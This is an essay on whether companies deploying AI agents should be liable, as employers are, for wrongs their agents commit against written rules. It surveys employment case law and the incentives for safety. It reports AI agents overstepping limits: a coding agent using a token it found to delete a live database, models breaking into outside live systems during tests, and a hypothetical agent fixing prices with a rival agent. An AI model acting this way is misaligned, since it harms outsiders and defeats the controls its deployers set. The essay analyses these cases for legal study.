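# Deployer Liability When AI Agents Break Written Rules, and Its Effect on Safety Incentives

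## The question, the parties and the kinds of written prohibition

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools or accounts with little step-by-step human direction. Companies use agents to write code and deal with customers, and usually give them written rules about what not to do. Agents sometimes break those rules, and when that harms an outsider, someone has to decide who pays. One possible answer comes from employment law, which has long held employers liable for the wrongs their employees commit on the job, often including acts the employer had forbidden. If courts or legislatures applied the same rule to companies that use AI agents, those companies could not avoid paying by pointing to their instructions and policies. They might then spend more on making agents safe, but also on documents that give only the appearance of safety.

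### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, 24 April 2026, it was using a coding agent for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere, running on Claude Opus 4.6, a model trained by Anthropic. Partway through the task, the agent encountered a credential that did not match.

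The company's founder, Crane, described what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post he put on X the next day. The agent looked for an API token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, a command to delete a storage volume that held the live customer database. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so the command deleted them too. The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

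Crane wrote the post before he knew that the data would be restored. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News that Railway had separate disaster backups and restored the data within thirty minutes after its chief executive contacted Crane.

PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into the agent's project configuration, and Cursor supplies standing instructions of its own. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules and stated that it had broken them. Crane called this a confession, which is too strong because a model's account of its own conduct, generated afterwards and on request, is weak evidence of why it acted. The agent's reply also quoted a rule beginning "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program engineers use to track versions of their code, so a strict reader could argue that the rule's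 wording didn't cover deleting a database volume, though its purpose plainly did. Another rule, against guessing, fits the case better. Whoever writes a prohibition must either foresee the act or trust the agent to generalize from the acts listed.

Still, the wording of PocketOS's rules mattered less than the token, which determined what the agent could do. Crane wrote, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". A system prompt is the block of standing instructions that accompanies every request to a model. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its own coding agent and a different product from Cursor. Written instructions shape what the model tries to do, while permission rules, which the surrounding software enforces, determine which attempts are allowed. Another page describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". A company that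 wants no deletions can write "never delete anything" or block the delete command, but only the block still works when the model makes a mistake.

Crane and Railway disagree about who was to blame for the token. Crane said that he had created it only to manage web domains, that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes, and that Railway offered no narrower kind. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens did exist, down to a single project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He granted that Railway's process for creating tokens made the broad one the easiest to get, and that deletions through the API took effect at once, while deletions through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since given the API the same delay. Some people on social media thought PocketOS had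 allowed the agent too much access. According to Information Age, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it".

That reply would matter a good deal in some lawsuits and very little in others. Suppose a rental company sued PocketOS for its lost Saturday. If PocketOS had to pay only for carelessness, the court would need to decide whether leaving a powerful token in a file was careless, and whether a sensible engineer would have known what the token could do. If PocketOS answered for its agent as it would for an employee, most of that inquiry would drop away. (The rental company would have other hurdles to clear, among them its contract with PocketOS and the reluctance of courts to award damages for purely financial loss.)

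### Developers, deployers and users

The developer is the company that trains the model, here Anthropic. The deployer is the company that gives an agent its tasks, access and instructions, here PocketOS. The user is the person who makes a particular request of the agent, here whoever at PocketOS gave it the staging task. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it runs agents built on its own models.

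Real cases fit these roles imperfectly. In *Incident 1469*, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Anysphere and Anthropic together as developers, and PocketOS as both the deployer and one of the harmed parties. Anysphere is hard to classify because it did not train Opus 4.6 but built the product around the model and wrote some of the instructions. For this reason, the consultant Brinsa (2026) objects in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that "developer" is too imprecise for a liability analysis, since a model maker, an application company, a systems integrator and a business customer may each control a different part of the chain. The objection is fair, but the split between developer and deployer is still useful because it matters a great deal whether the company that pays can change the model itself or only the conditions under which it works. By that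 test, Anysphere is closer to PocketOS than to Anthropic, at least where it runs another company's model.

A written prohibition is any text that forbids an act. All of these companies write such texts, which differ in whom they address.

Some written prohibitions are instructions to the software agent, as PocketOS's project rules were. Such an instruction can prevent harm directly, to the extent that the model follows it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude follows specific, concise instructions more consistently.

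A usage policy sets rules for users. An employer might forbid its staff to run agents on live customer data, or a software company might forbid its customers to use an assistant for fraud. The agent may never receive the text. If the policy prevents anything, it does so by changing what people ask the agent to do.

A contract term is directed at another company. A developer's terms of service might bar deployers from using a model for certain kinds of work, or a deployer's terms might disclaim responsibility for lost data. A contract term cannot stop an agent from deleting a database, though the threat of a claim for breach may make the other company more careful. A contract more reliably settles which signatory bears the loss afterwards. Someone who did not sign it ordinarily keeps the right to sue.

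### Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

Suppose a bakery's delivery driver hits a cyclist. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, so to hold the bakery liable for its own negligence, the cyclist must show that it did something careless, such as sending out a van with worn brakes. Strict liability is liability for harm however careful the defendant was. Under a strict rule for delivery vans, the bakery would owe the cyclist damages even if nobody had made a mistake. Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong, without any fault of one's own. If the driver hit the cyclist because he was looking at his phone, the bakery would have to pay even if its vans, hiring and training were faultless.

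An employer's vicarious liability is called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the superior answer". Under this doctrine, the bakery will usually be liable even if it had banned phones at the wheel. The doctrine covers only acts within the scope of employment, meaning those connected closely enough with the assigned work for the employer to answer for them. If the driver took the van to another city to see a friend and hit someone there, the bakery would have a good defense.

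Employer-style liability for AI agents would carry this over. The deployer would pay for wrongs its agent committed within its assigned work, even if the deployer had forbidden them. The deployer would be liable even if its own conduct was faultless, but this is narrower than strict liability for all harm, because the agent must have done something that counts as a wrong. It is unclear what would count as a wrong by software, or how to define the scope of an agent's work. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort law, compares an agent's autonomous drift to an employee's "frolic and detour". An employer still pays when a worker strays a little from the job (a detour), but not when he abandons it for his own purposes (a frolic). The PocketOS deletion looks more like a terrible way of doing the assigned work than a departure from it. The agent had to get past a credential problem, and by Abdelwahab's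 account it treated deletion as a reasonable step toward a fix.

It is unsettled how far existing law already goes in this direction. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, advises that general rules of vicarious liability can make companies responsible for what agents do, and that the practical questions will be about what permissions, credentials and instructions a company gave them. The firm also reads a California statute as rejecting the idea that an AI system's autonomy breaks the chain of responsibility. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay after its chatbot promised a passenger a refund that the airline's fare rules did not allow. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts this case among other early harms. But in September 2026, with OpenAI facing a lawsuit over attacks by its agents, Anthropic was still warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open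 legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

### The argument under test

The case for employer-style liability as a spur to safety runs as follows.

1. The deployer pays for the harm its agent does, whatever its documents forbid.
2. Documents that prevent no harm therefore save it nothing.
3. It can take measures that do prevent harm.
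4. It expects to bear the cost if it does not take them.

Therefore the deployer will put its money into real safety work, meaning measures that lower the chance or the size of harm.

An example with invented numbers shows how this is supposed to work. Suppose a deployer faces a 2 percent chance each year that its agent will do $1 million of damage to outsiders, an expected cost of $20,000 a year. Narrower access tokens would cost $5,000 a year and halve the chance, saving $10,000, so they are worth buying. A new usage policy that also costs $5,000 a year but leaves the chance at 2 percent would save nothing. If courts excuse the deployer half the time because it has a policy, however, the policy saves the deployer as much as the tokens would, even though it doesn't prevent any accidents.

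Real safety work is different for deployers than for developers. "Alignment investment" generally means training models to do what their makers and users intend, but most deployers don't train models. PocketOS had no way to retrain Opus 4.6, and it had already chosen what Crane considered the best model on the market. A deployer can test agents before relying on them, restrict what they can reach, monitor what they do, and keep backups they cannot access. It can also pay more for a safer agent or switch suppliers. Some of the pressure then reaches the developer indirectly, through prices and lost sales, but a small customer exerts very little of it.

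This is one reason to doubt that the deployer is the right company to hold liable. Haykel argues that developers can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else because they control the system's design, training data and safety protocols. But he mainly compares developers with users, who lack both expertise and control. A deployer does control access, which mattered most at PocketOS.

Each of the four premises can fail. A deployer might not pay at all if courts decline to treat it as an employer. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that courts should decline, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape what an agent does, while the doctrine assumes one principal directing one agent.

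Documentation might save a company money even where it is no defense to the main claim, because the same incident can also lead to a regulator's inquiry or a negligence suit, where the company will want to show its paperwork. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, tells companies to think about how they document their risk controls, because jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable and as a sign of inadequate safeguards. The advice is sensible, but a company could follow it without changing any of its controls.

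Deployers may also be unable to do much about the harm. Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for wayward agents, might not be effective when AI agents make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger. The PocketOS incident is evidence to the contrary, at least for accidents of its kind. A token with narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion, and a delay would have made it reversible. Neither required anyone to understand the model, but only Railway, not PocketOS, could have imposed the delay.

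And a deployer may not expect to bear the cost. A small company can be judgment-proof, meaning that it can do more damage than it has money to pay for, and some victims never find out what happened to them or never sue. Monitoring can also uncover wrongs that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so a company that watches its agents closely may end up paying more than one that does not.

If enough of this goes wrong, the predicted result is paper compliance rather than real safety work. Paper compliance means policies, training and certificates that satisfy a legal test without appreciably reducing harm. A company practicing it would respond to the PocketOS story with a longer usage policy, another "never" in the system prompt and an annual course for its engineers, but would leave the token in the file. Companies can do both, and the same measure can serve either purpose, since an instruction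 that the model usually follows does prevent some harm. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the company would still pay for the measure if no court, regulator or customer could learn of it.

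## Why employers answer for acts they have forbidden

The argument for employer-style liability assumes that a deployer is liable for its agent's wrongs even when its written rules forbid them. Employers have been subject to roughly that rule for three centuries. Judges gave quite different reasons for it, and only some of those reasons concern preventing harm. The rule also has exceptions, and in some of them the employer's prohibition matters.

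### From a field fire to the omnibus card

Textbooks often start with *Turberville v Stampe* (1697). A servant lit a fire in his master's field as part of the farm work, it spread to the neighbor's heath, and the neighbor sued the master. Chief Justice Holt said the master would be liable though he had given "no express command", because the law would presume his authority for work done for his benefit. That reasoning covers acts the master didn't order, which are different from acts he forbade. Modern retellings sometimes add that the master had told the servant how to light fires and that the servant ignored him, but no such order appears in the old reports that Wambaugh collected in a casebook on agency law, or in another report, *Turberville v Stamp In BR*. The High Court of Australia's *Bugge v Brown* (1919) did involve an ignored order. A landowner gave a farm worker raw meat for his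 midday meal and told him where to cook it. The worker lit his fire somewhere else, it spread, and a majority of the court held the landowner liable.

An early English case of real disobedience is *Nickson v Brohan* (1712), also in Wambaugh's collection. One Saturday morning, a master sent his servant to Sir Stephen Evans, a banker, to exchange a note for money or bank bills, and then to exchange those for exchequer notes, a form of government debt. To save himself the trip to Evans, the servant gave the note to another man in exchange for a bank bill and didn't tell his master. Evans failed on the Monday. Chief Justice Parker at first thought the other man should bear the loss, since the servant had acted directly against orders. A juror changed his mind by pointing out that an outsider can't know what a servant's orders are. The full court agreed, saying that if private instructions could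 cancel a servant's general authority, "there would be an end of all dealing but with the master". This concern for commerce gives little reason to hold a master liable to a stranger hit by a cart, who never relied on anybody's authority.

The leading case on written orders is *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862). London's horse buses competed for passengers in the street, and the company gave its drivers a card of regulations under which a driver "must not on any account race with or obstruct another omnibus". On the road to Kensington, one of the company's drivers pulled across a rival bus to stop it from passing and forced it onto a bank, where it overturned. He testified that he had done it on purpose, to treat the other driver as that driver had treated him. The jury awarded the rival's owner £35. The company appealed, arguing that a driver who wilfully did what the card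 forbade was not doing his job.

Five of the six judges upheld the verdict, one of them with considerable doubt. Justice Willes thought the card irrelevant, because the law would be futile if it allowed an employer, "by giving secret instructions to his servant, to discharge himself from liability". A system prompt is secret in the same sense, since the people an agent may harm never see it. Willes also observed that the driver's job included taking as much money as he could in competition with other buses, so the company had given its drivers a reason to obstruct while forbidding it on the card. Justice Byles said that an employer could plead contrary instructions in ninety-nine out of a hundred reckless driving cases, and that if the company's argument succeeded, drivers would come to court and exaggerate their own misconduct to clear their employers.

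Justice Wightman dissented. The company had not employed the driver to obstruct other buses and had expressly told him not to, so Wightman could not see why that prohibition was irrelevant to what the job included. His argument had some merit, and a version of it survives in the English cases on the scope of a job.

### Scope of employment

American courts take much of their vocabulary from the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law published by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges. Under Section 230 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*, an act may be within the scope of employment "although forbidden, or done in a forbidden manner". Whether a forbidden act is within the scope depends on other considerations, including whether the employer had reason to expect such an act, whether the employer supplied the instrument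 that did the harm, and how far the worker departed from the normal way of getting an authorized result.

The newer version, section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), counts an act as within the scope of employment if the employee was doing assigned work or otherwise acting under the employer's control. An act is outside the scope if it occurs within an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The section doesn't mention prohibitions, but section 8.09 requires an agent (in the legal sense, a person who acts for another) to follow the principal's lawful instructions. A disobedient employee has therefore wronged the employer, who can discipline or perhaps sue him, but the injured outsider still has a claim against the employer.

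An employer's prohibition is evidence of what a worker's job covered, but it does not by itself settle whether the employer is liable. In *Brown v Great Atlantic and Pacific Tea Co*, a New York court said that an employer could show its instructions to the jury, which would consider them in deciding whether the employee had nevertheless acted within the scope of his employment. The New Jersey Superior Court has quoted a blunter formula, under which the employer is liable for an act within that scope even if he had "expressly forbidden" it, whatever the worker's motive.

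### When a prohibition defines the job

English judges tried to define more exactly when an employer's prohibition matters. In *Plumb v Cobden Flour Mills Co Ltd*, a 1914 workers' compensation case, Lord Dunedin distinguished prohibitions that "limit the sphere of employment" from those that deal only with conduct within it. A worker who breaks a rule about how to do his job is still doing it. If he does a kind of work the employer never gave him, the employer may escape liability.

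In *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), as in *Limpus*, a London bus worker drove in a way his employer had forbidden. Carberry, a conductor, moved a bus a short distance in a garage and crushed a man between two vehicles. According to the judgment on BAILII, an online law library, his employer had told him many times not to drive in any circumstances. The Court of Appeal held that this prohibition defined the scope of his employment, so London Transport was not liable. The New Mexico Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Lang v. Cruz* (1964). A laborer hired to irrigate and pick cotton took a tractor, against instructions he had never disobeyed before, and had a collision. His employer was not liable, even though the laborer may have been fetching hay hooks for the farm as well as his own boots.

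A rough way to apply Lord Dunedin's distinction is to imagine the job without the prohibition. The *Limpus* driver would still have been a driver. The conductor's case is harder, because he might well have moved buses around the garage if nobody had told him not to. In his case the ban, though only words, changed what the job included.

The cases on lifts show how hard this is to apply. In *Twine v Bean's Express* (1946), a van driver gave a man a lift, which his employer had expressly forbidden, and killed him by careless driving. The Court of Appeal reasoned that the driver was doing his job by driving the van, but was also doing something outside it by giving the lift. The employer was therefore not liable for the passenger's death, although it would presumably have been liable if the same careless driving had killed a pedestrian.

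*Rose v Plenty* (1975) had the opposite result. A milkman let a thirteen-year-old boy help on his round, against his employer's orders, and the boy was hurt because the milkman drove the milk float carelessly. Two of the three judges held the employer liable, with Lord Justice Lawton dissenting. Lord Justice Scarman conceded that giving the boy a lift, taken by itself, was not part of the milkman's employment. But the milkman's job was to deliver milk, collect empties and obtain payment, and he had carried the boy to help with that work, so he was doing his job in a forbidden way. The passenger in *Twine* had contributed nothing to the van driver's work.

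The outcome depends largely on how broadly the judge describes the act. "Carrying a child" is outside a milkman's job, but "delivering milk with a child's help" is inside it. Employers are unlikely to avoid liability by rewording a rule about how to do assigned work, for example by replacing "do not obstruct other buses" with "you are not employed to obstruct other buses". Wightman said nearly the same thing in *Limpus* and did not persuade the other judges. Employers have had more success where the forbidden act was a different kind of work, such as driving a bus instead of collecting fares.

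### Frolics and vendettas

Even without a prohibition, an employer is not liable for everything a worker does with its property. The usual authority is *Joel v Morison* (1834), also in Wambaugh. A cart knocked down a man in Bishopsgate Street, in the City of London, and broke a bone in his leg. Witnesses for the cart's owner swore that the cart travelled only between Burton Crescent Mews and Finchley and never entered the City. The injured man's lawyer suggested that the owner's servants might have made a detour to see a friend.

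Baron Parke told the jury that the owner was liable if the driver was on the owner's business and took a detour, even against implied orders, but not if the driver was "going on a frolic of his own" and not on the owner's business at all. The jury found for the injured man and awarded £30.

The UK Supreme Court relied on the same idea in its 2020 decision on the supermarket chain Morrisons. Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor with a grudge over a disciplinary warning, was assigned to pass payroll data to the company's outside auditors. He did so, but kept a copy and put the personal details of nearly 100,000 employees online. Two lower courts held Morrisons liable. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Skelton's access to the data through his job was not enough to make Morrisons liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta against his employer and not furthering its business.

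The *Limpus* driver also acted out of spite, but toward a competitor, and his act helped his employer get ahead of another bus. Skelton meant to harm his own employer. Motive matters a great deal in cases this close to the limit of employer liability, so they will be difficult to decide when a worker's motives are hard to establish.

### From damages to criminal conviction

These were all claims for compensation, but in *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to crime. The railroad's traffic managers had agreed to refund part of the published rate on sugar shipped from New York to Detroit, typically 5 of the 23 cents charged per hundred pounds, to keep a Detroit dealer from shipping by water. The federal Elkins Act made such rebates a crime and treated the acts of a carrier's employees as the carrier's own. The trial court fined the railroad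 $108,000.

The railroad argued that neither its directors nor its shareholders had authorized the rebates. The Court answered that companies already paid damages for what their agents did in the course of employment, even "against the express orders of the principal", and that a criminal penalty went "only a step farther". The opinion contains no sign that the railroad had forbidden the rebates.

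The prohibition arose in *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (Browning, 1972), a federal appeals court case from Portland, Oregon. Local businesses had formed an association to attract conventions. It asked hotel suppliers to give it 1 percent of their sales to member hotels, and the hotels agreed to favor suppliers who paid and buy less from those who did not. This was an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. Western International Hotels, not Hilton, was appealing its conviction.

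Western's president testified that making purchases depend on such contributions was against company policy. The manager of its Portland hotel and his assistant testified that the hotel bought solely on price, quality and service, and that they had twice told the purchasing agent to take no part in the boycott. The purchasing agent confirmed all this but said he had threatened a supplier anyway, out of anger and "personal pique" toward the supplier's representative.

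The agent made his threat using his complete authority over which suppliers the hotel used, even though acting out of pique sounds like a frolic. The trial judge had defined scope of employment as acting on the corporation's behalf in the agent's general line of work. Western did not object to that definition, only to the further instruction that a corporation is responsible even when the conduct is contrary to its orders or stated policies.

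Browning upheld the conviction, mainly because of how businesses behave. Owners press managers for profit, and managers press their subordinates. Under that pressure, a general instruction to obey the antitrust laws is among the least likely to be taken seriously, because obeying would probably cost the company money. Large firms also delegate so much that outsiders have trouble finding the individuals responsible, while the company keeps the profits. He concluded that a company could not clear itself by "issuing general instructions without undertaking to enforce those instructions" in a way that matched the obvious risks.

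### The reasons for making employers pay

Browning's reasoning is about deterrence, and Holt had given an earlier version of it. In *Sir Robert Wayland's Case* (1690), a servant kept money that his master had given him to pay the week's bills. Holt made the master pay the tradesmen, because "the master at his peril ought to take care what servants he employs". An employer chooses, pays, supervises and equips its workers. If a card of rules were a complete defense, the employer would have less reason to do these things carefully. Economists have since built formal models of this idea.

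Other judges cared more about the victim. Willes said in *Limpus* that there was virtually no remedy against a bus driver, so the law had to provide one against "some person capable of paying damages". A prohibition is irrelevant to this compensation argument because the victim's loss is the same with or without it. A related argument is that an employer can spread the loss over its customers through prices, or over many firms through insurance, whereas the loss might ruin a single victim.

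Judge Henry Friendly found neither these arguments nor deterrence sufficient in *Bushey v. United States* (1968). A drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning at night to his ship in a Brooklyn drydock, turned wheels on the dock wall that controlled the valves. Water flooded the dock's tanks, the ship slid off its blocks, and both ship and dock partly sank. The government argued, correctly, that the sailor had not been trying to serve his employer.

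Friendly held the government liable, but he doubted that this would prevent accidents. If dock owners had to bear such losses, their insurers might push them to put locks on the valves, but making shipowners pay was much less likely to prevent accidents. He also did not think it was enough that the government could afford the damages. He relied instead on a "deeply rooted sentiment" that a business cannot justly disclaim accidents characteristic of its activities. Sailors come back drunk, and a drydock that takes in a ship with its crew aboard is exposed to what drunken sailors do. He thought the government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

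Friendly's view goes further than section 7.07, under which the sailor's act would probably count as an independent course of conduct. A bus company prints a card forbidding drivers to obstruct other buses because it knows that drivers do this. On Friendly's view, the card is therefore, if anything, evidence for the victim, and one could say the same of PocketOS's rule against destructive commands.

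Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* gives a similar justification that doesn't rely on deterrence. Agency law lets people benefit from acting through others, so it should also make them bear the foreseeable costs.

If making employers pay led to no additional precautions, the deterrence argument would fail. The compensation argument would survive if the employer had the money, and the loss-spreading argument would survive if the employer could insure or raise its prices. Both would be weaker, because lawsuits are an expensive way to move money and a victim's own insurance might do it more cheaply. Neither explains why the employer should pay rather than some other rich company. The argument from characteristic risk does explain that, and it would be unaffected. If liability made employers less careful, however, its defenders would have to weigh the justice of making employers pay against the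 additional injuries.

### Fairness to the careful employer

The main objection to the rule is that it makes firms pay when they did nothing wrong. Holt answered this for civil cases in *Hern v Nichols* (1708), in which a merchant's overseas agent had sold one kind of silk as another. The merchant and the buyer were both honest, but one of them had to bear the loss. Holt thought it more reasonable for the merchant to bear it, since he had trusted the agent and the buyer was a stranger. The answer works because an innocent party loses either way, so leaving the loss with the victim is no fairer.

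The argument that someone must bear the loss does not justify punishment, because nobody has to bear a fine. A conviction is also a statement that the defendant deserves blame. Holt himself held the merchant answerable civilly but not criminally. Parke took a similar view of the cart's owner in *Joel v Morison*, telling the jury that since the master was guilty of no offence, the damages should be reasonable.

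The railroad raised this objection in 1909, arguing that a fine on the company punished innocent stockholders without a hearing. The Supreme Court replied that the corporation profits from the transaction and can act only through its agents. It added that the laws against rebates had proved impossible to enforce effectively while only individuals faced punishment. The argument from profit is reasonable where managers broke the law to win business for the railroad, but less convincing where a purchasing agent broke it because he lost his temper.

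Browning acknowledged that legal scholars had argued "forcefully" against convicting companies for unauthorized acts, but answered that the choice belonged to Congress. He also inferred that the threat of conviction might spur companies to prevent violations, since they fight so hard to avoid being convicted. That inference is shaky, because a conviction hurts a company, and gives it reason to fight, whether or not it could have controlled the employee. Browning's reasoning also makes the defense of criminal liability depend much more on deterrence than Holt's defense of civil liability does.

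Browning's remark about unenforced instructions supports a different reply, that Western was less careful than it seemed. It had told its purchasing agent what not to do but left him in complete control of purchasing. A company that had supervised him properly would have a much stronger complaint, but it too could have been convicted under the jury instruction.

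## Whether the employer rule can apply to software

Under the employer rule, an employer is liable only if its employee committed a wrong. The bus company in *Limpus* had to pay because its driver had wronged the owner of the other bus, who could have sued the driver instead. Software is not a legal person, so an AI agent has no legal duties to break, and nobody can sue or prosecute it. A deployer can therefore argue that its agent committed no wrong for which the deployer could be liable.

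### The missing wrongdoer

For many accidents this argument gives the deployer little protection, because the victim can sue the deployer for its own carelessness. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes two such claims that American law already allows against those who work through others: negligent selection, for choosing an unsuitable agent without proper checks, and negligent supervision, for failing to watch it. Both require the victim to prove that the deployer was at fault, and much of the point of employer-style liability is to spare victims from having to prove this.

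The gap is wider where the law defines a wrong partly by the wrongdoer's state of mind. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, notes that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him from a Bloomberg report.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the live systems of three organizations during cybersecurity evaluations. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether either company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, which covers intentional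 access to a computer without authorization. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly broke in this way would have committed a crime. But the models are not people, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face.

Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, doubts that a prosecution would succeed. He thinks the company would have to be at least reckless, by which he means substantially certain that the crime would occur and willing to go ahead anyway. But he adds that such incidents should be easier to foresee now that they have begun to happen. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, several law firms have told clients that no court has yet considered how to determine intent when a program causes the intrusion.

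Corporations have no minds either, so the law looks to the intent of their staff. A company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", in a phrase quoted in Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (scienter is the guilty knowledge that many crimes require). In the Hilton case, that employee was the hotel's purchasing agent. If software had made the same threat to the same supplier, the prosecutor would have had no employee whose intent could make the hotel liable. California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it does not establish that anyone committed a wrong.

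### A price-fixing agent

The proposed solutions are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy timber. The instructions in the agent's system prompt are to buy as cheaply as possible and never to contact competitors. On a trading platform, the agent meets a rival furniture maker's purchasing agent, and the two agree by message that neither will pay more than $400 per cubic meter. A sawmill that sells to both companies loses $200,000 before anyone reads the messages.

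American antitrust law forbids competing buyers, like competing sellers, to fix prices. The case is hard because the offense is the agreement itself. Two companies may lawfully reach the same price by watching the market, so the sawmill must show that somebody made an agreement, and no human at either company knew of one.

Several scholars would solve this by comparing the agent with a person in the same job. Anat Lior proposes extending respondeat superior to AI systems by analogy. Mihailis Diamantis would treat an algorithm's act as the corporation's own where the corporation controls the algorithm and benefits from it. In a 2024 essay, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and argue that the law should apply objective standards to what such systems do, so that a company cannot reduce its duties by replacing a person with a program.

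On this approach, the court needs only the messages and the ordinary law of price-fixing. It asks whether a human buyer who sent the same messages would have made an illegal agreement. He would have, so the furniture maker is liable, and its written ban is no more a defense than the Portland hotel's instructions were. If both agents had settled on $400 without communicating, a human buyer in the same position would not have broken the law, so the company would not be liable.

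The comparison is less helpful when the alleged wrong is carelessness. *Acting with AI* proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for such cases, but software makes different mistakes than people do. An agent might check ten thousand invoices more accurately than any clerk and then pay one that a trainee would have recognized as a fake. A court that compared the agent with a person on each invoice would hold the deployer liable for that mistake, while a court that compared their overall records might not. The first approach is closer to how courts treat people, since a driver who carelessly hits a cyclist is liable even if his record was perfect until then.

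Treating the agent as the deployer's tool seems simpler, because only the deployer's own conduct would matter, as it does when someone fixes prices by telephone. The furniture maker deployed a purchasing program and told it not to talk to competitors. On those facts, the furniture maker agreed to nothing, and its ban is close to a complete defense. The sawmill would need another claim, such as carelessness in connecting the program to an open messaging channel. *Acting with AI* leaves what it calls pure tool use to the ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings, under which the sawmill's claim would be against whoever made or sold the agent.

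A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, also treats the company as the only actor but reaches the opposite result. It proposes that anyone who deploys an AI model should be liable for the model's actions as if for their own. Where the law requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. The post's stated aim is to make companies reduce harm instead of investing in "bureaucratic processes that render them blameless". The furniture maker would pay under this rule, but the agent would no longer be much like a telephone, because the court would examine its intentions.

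Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, offer a way to do that without deciding whether software has a mind. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, summarize their paper. Courts have always inferred intent from conduct and have long attributed it to corporations, so Gervais and Nay would have them ask how a system functioned. They list five factors:

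- the system's autonomy, meaning the gap between what a human directed and what the system did;
- whether it kept pursuing a goal past obstacles;
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust;
- how hard its behavior is to explain or reconstruct;
- the setting in which it was working.

The furniture maker's ban makes the agent's conduct look more intentional under the first factor, because the gap between what the company told the agent to do and what it did is as wide as it could be. The second factor would depend on the agents' messages. If the rival's agent at first refused and the furniture maker's agent came back with a better offer, the case for intent would be strong. The fourth factor fits less well, because it is hard to prove anything about a system that is hard to explain, whatever its goal was. Lee and colleagues note that the five factors are not yet elements of a recognized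 legal test. The factors also do not determine who pays, since Gervais and Nay would allow attribution to developers, deployers, integrators or users. On attribution, Lee and colleagues advise defendants to rely on how they limited the agent's authority and on controls such as approval gates and logs, but a bare instruction is weak evidence of either.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* would give victims some of what the employer rule would, without attributing anything to the software. He would keep negligence as the basic rule, with two changes. Companies would owe a duty of care even for purely economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a seriously wrongful human would. And where a model's behavior closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The sawmill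 would benefit from both changes. But Ramakrishnan is writing about developers, so the defendant would be the company that trained the model, and the furniture maker's ban would help the sawmill mainly as evidence that the model did not do what its customers could expect.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes creating the missing legal person. They worry about a prior problem, identifying which AI system did the harm. In one of their examples, a home assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. The copies consult other companies' agents, and three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the one that authorized the connection.

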